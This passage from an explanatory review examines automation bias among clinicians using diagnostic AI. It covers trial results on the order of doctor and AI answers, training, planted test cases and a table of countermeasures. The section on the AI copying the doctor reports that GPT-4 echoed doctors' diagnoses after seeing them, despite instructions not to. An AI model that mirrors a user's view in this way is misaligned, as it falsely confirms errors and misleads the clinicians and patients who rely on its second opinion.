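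Having clinicians commit to an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't prevent automation bias. Doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study and radiologists in Pesapane and colleagues' study did this, but still gave up many correct answers when the AI was wrong.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared giving doctors the AI's opinion before and after they formed their own. Seventy American doctors diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven got the AI's opinion at the start. The other 43 answered first using ordinary resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The AI then gave its own view, listed where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticised each possible diagnosis. Doctors in the AI-first group could ask for the same comparison later.

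Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when the AI came second and 85% when it came first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

That result casts doubt on the idea that doctors should always commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. The AI alone scored 87%, so anchoring on its answer would usually have helped. Because the trial included no planted errors, it can't show which order better protects doctors against wrong advice. Anchoring would hurt when the AI is wrong, so the best order may depend on how often that happens.

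Some doctors did worse after consulting the AI, even though it performed well. Among doctors who answered before consulting it, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The 75% score came from these doctors' first answers, and no group reconsidered its answers without AI, so part of the improvement could have come from thinking again.

Cases took an average of 688 seconds when doctors went first and 631 seconds when the AI did, but the difference was not statistically significant. After the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became significant. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would need about another half hour.

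### When the AI copies the doctor

Anchoring can affect the AI too. Everett and colleagues checked in 58 cases whether the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. It did in only 3% of cases when the AI had not seen the doctor's answers, but in 48% when it had, despite instructions to ignore them in its own analysis. The 3% figure also suggests that doctors who saw the AI's list first weren't simply copying it.

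If an AI repeats a doctor's own diagnosis to her, she may think that a second opinion has confirmed it. If she was wrong, the AI has made her more confident in her mistake. A sensible remedy would be for the software to save its answer before it receives hers, and to show it only after she has committed to her diagnosis. Neither would then influence the other's initial answer.

Having AI criticise a doctor's reasoning is promising because it gives her specific points to check. Everett and colleagues tested a customised system that offered such criticism. They credit it with better results than those of an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, in which doctors saw the same cases but gained no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4. However, 32% of doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the newer one, so greater familiarity could explain some of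 the improvement. The newer trial also had no group that received the AI's opinion without the offer of criticism, so it couldn't isolate the criticism's effect. In 10% of the cases where the AI gave its opinion after the doctor, the system failed to display its comparison of the two.

### Training and practice

Teaching people about automation bias has had limited success. NEJM Clinician reports that the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet errors in ChatGPT's advice still lowered their scores. Students in Skitka's research made fewer commission errors after learning about the problem, but no fewer omission errors. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on diagnosis in which measures applied at the moment of decision worked better than education beforehand. This is plausible, because a doctor may remember a lecture but not recognise when to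 apply it.

Medical schools are trying more practical teaching. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year students that paired a chatbot exercise with a lecture on what AI can and can't do. It notes that research on automation bias at this stage of training is still limited.

Experiencing a system's failures may reduce automation bias more than hearing about them. In Manzey and colleagues' space-capsule simulation, students who had received a wrong diagnosis were much less likely to accept another one later. But the students were not clinicians, and the study tested the effect only within one session. A training course made up mostly of failures could also produce the excessive distrust that Strong and colleagues describe. To avoid this, instructors could mix wrong advice with plenty of correct advice and score trainees on how they respond to both.

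*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice. It also advises doctors to make an independent first assessment, look systematically for contradictions, and take a diagnostic time-out when the AI's advice conflicts with their bedside findings. These are recommendations rather than trial results. The time-out also depends on the doctor noticing the conflict, and most of the students who were misled in the space-capsule simulation seem not to have noticed one.

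### Keeping clinicians alert and in practice

Hospitals could also plant test cases in ordinary work. If one in 1,600 unmarked mammograms contains a cancer that the software has missed, a reader who sees 100 of them a day will meet one about every 16 working days. One planted case a day would give her about 17 times as much practice at finding missed cancers and add only 1% to the number of mammograms she reads. If the software showed her the answer immediately, she would also get the individual feedback that improved monitoring in laboratory experiments on accountability.

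Test cases would also measure vigilance. If the reader found 70 of 100 planted cancers, the hospital could estimate her true detection rate as 70%, give or take about 9 percentage points. The main drawback might be false alarms, because a reader who expects planted cancers may recall more healthy women for tests. The hospital would need to count those recalls and make sure that no planted result reached a real patient's record.

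Regular work without AI, a proposed remedy for lost skill, may not be enough. In the Polish colonoscopy study, endoscopists still performed 47% of their procedures without AI after it was introduced, yet their detection rate in those procedures fell. If AI caused the fall, that much unassisted work did not prevent it. Practice with feedback might work better, since endoscopists can't learn from missed polyps unless they find out about them.

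Patients would also lose the AI's help during those periods. In the Polish study, after AI was introduced, the share of patients in whom endoscopists found adenomas was 2.9 percentage points higher with AI than without it. If that difference were due to the AI, doing 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without it would mean finding adenomas in about three fewer patients. A hospital might accept that loss if working without AI kept endoscopists competent for days when the system failed, but simulated cases could provide some of the practice without the risk to patients.

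Lower workload should help with vigilance, because people in the 1993 flight simulation caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. However, occasional interruptions did not significantly change medical students' automation bias in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment. A hospital would probably have to remove a continuous competing task, such as answering the phone while reading scans. That takes staff time, which hospitals often buy AI to save. A hospital could at least use some of the saved time for checking instead of filling all of it with more patients.

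### Matching the measure to the problem

A clinician may weigh advice badly, stop paying attention or lose a skill, and a measure aimed at one of these problems may not help with the others. A red signal can help a doctor doubt a wrong diagnosis, but it won't help her find a cancer that the software missed. Most of the measures researchers have tested concern how people weigh advice, and those aimed at vigilance and skill have weaker or less direct support.

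| Measure | Main target | Evidence | Effect | Cost | Tested in clinicians? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | Weighing advice | Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians | Recovered about 2.3 of 11.3 points lost to biased advice; not significant | Effort to interpret; explanations can increase trust in wrong advice | Yes |
| Accuracy reminder and coloured signals | Weighing advice | Qazi and colleagues, 72 doctors | Scores 7.6 points higher, with right and wrong advice combined | Extra model ratings; false warnings likely when most advice is right | Yes |
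| Withholding uncertain advice | Weighing advice | Calculation only | Helps if the withheld advice is wrong often enough | No help with many hard cases; silence may reassure | A proposal |
| Forcing functions | Weighing advice | Buçinca and colleagues, 199 online workers | Followed 48% of wrong suggestions instead of 64%; no overall gain | Up to 30 seconds per decision; felt more complex | No |
| Doctor answers first, then AI responds with criticism | Weighing advice | Everett and colleagues, 70 doctors | 6.8 points above first answers; no clear overall difference from AI first | About 1 to 1.5 minutes more per case than AI first | Yes, without planted errors |
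| Teaching about automation bias | Weighing advice | Skitka, 144 students | Fewer commission errors, no fewer omission errors | Teaching time | Not in this experiment |
| Experience of failures | Vigilance and weighing advice | Manzey and colleagues, 88 students | 4.5% accepted a later wrong diagnosis, against 20.4% | Possible excessive distrust | No |
| Planted test cases | Vigilance | Calculation only | More practice and a measure of missed findings | About 1% more reading at one case a day; possible false alarms | A proposal |
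| Lower workload | Vigilance | Parasuraman and colleagues, 40 people | Good monitoring when it was the only task | Staff time | No |
| Periods without AI | Skill | Budzyń and colleagues, 19 endoscopists | Detection fell although 47% of later procedures had no AI | Patients lose the AI's help | Only indirectly |
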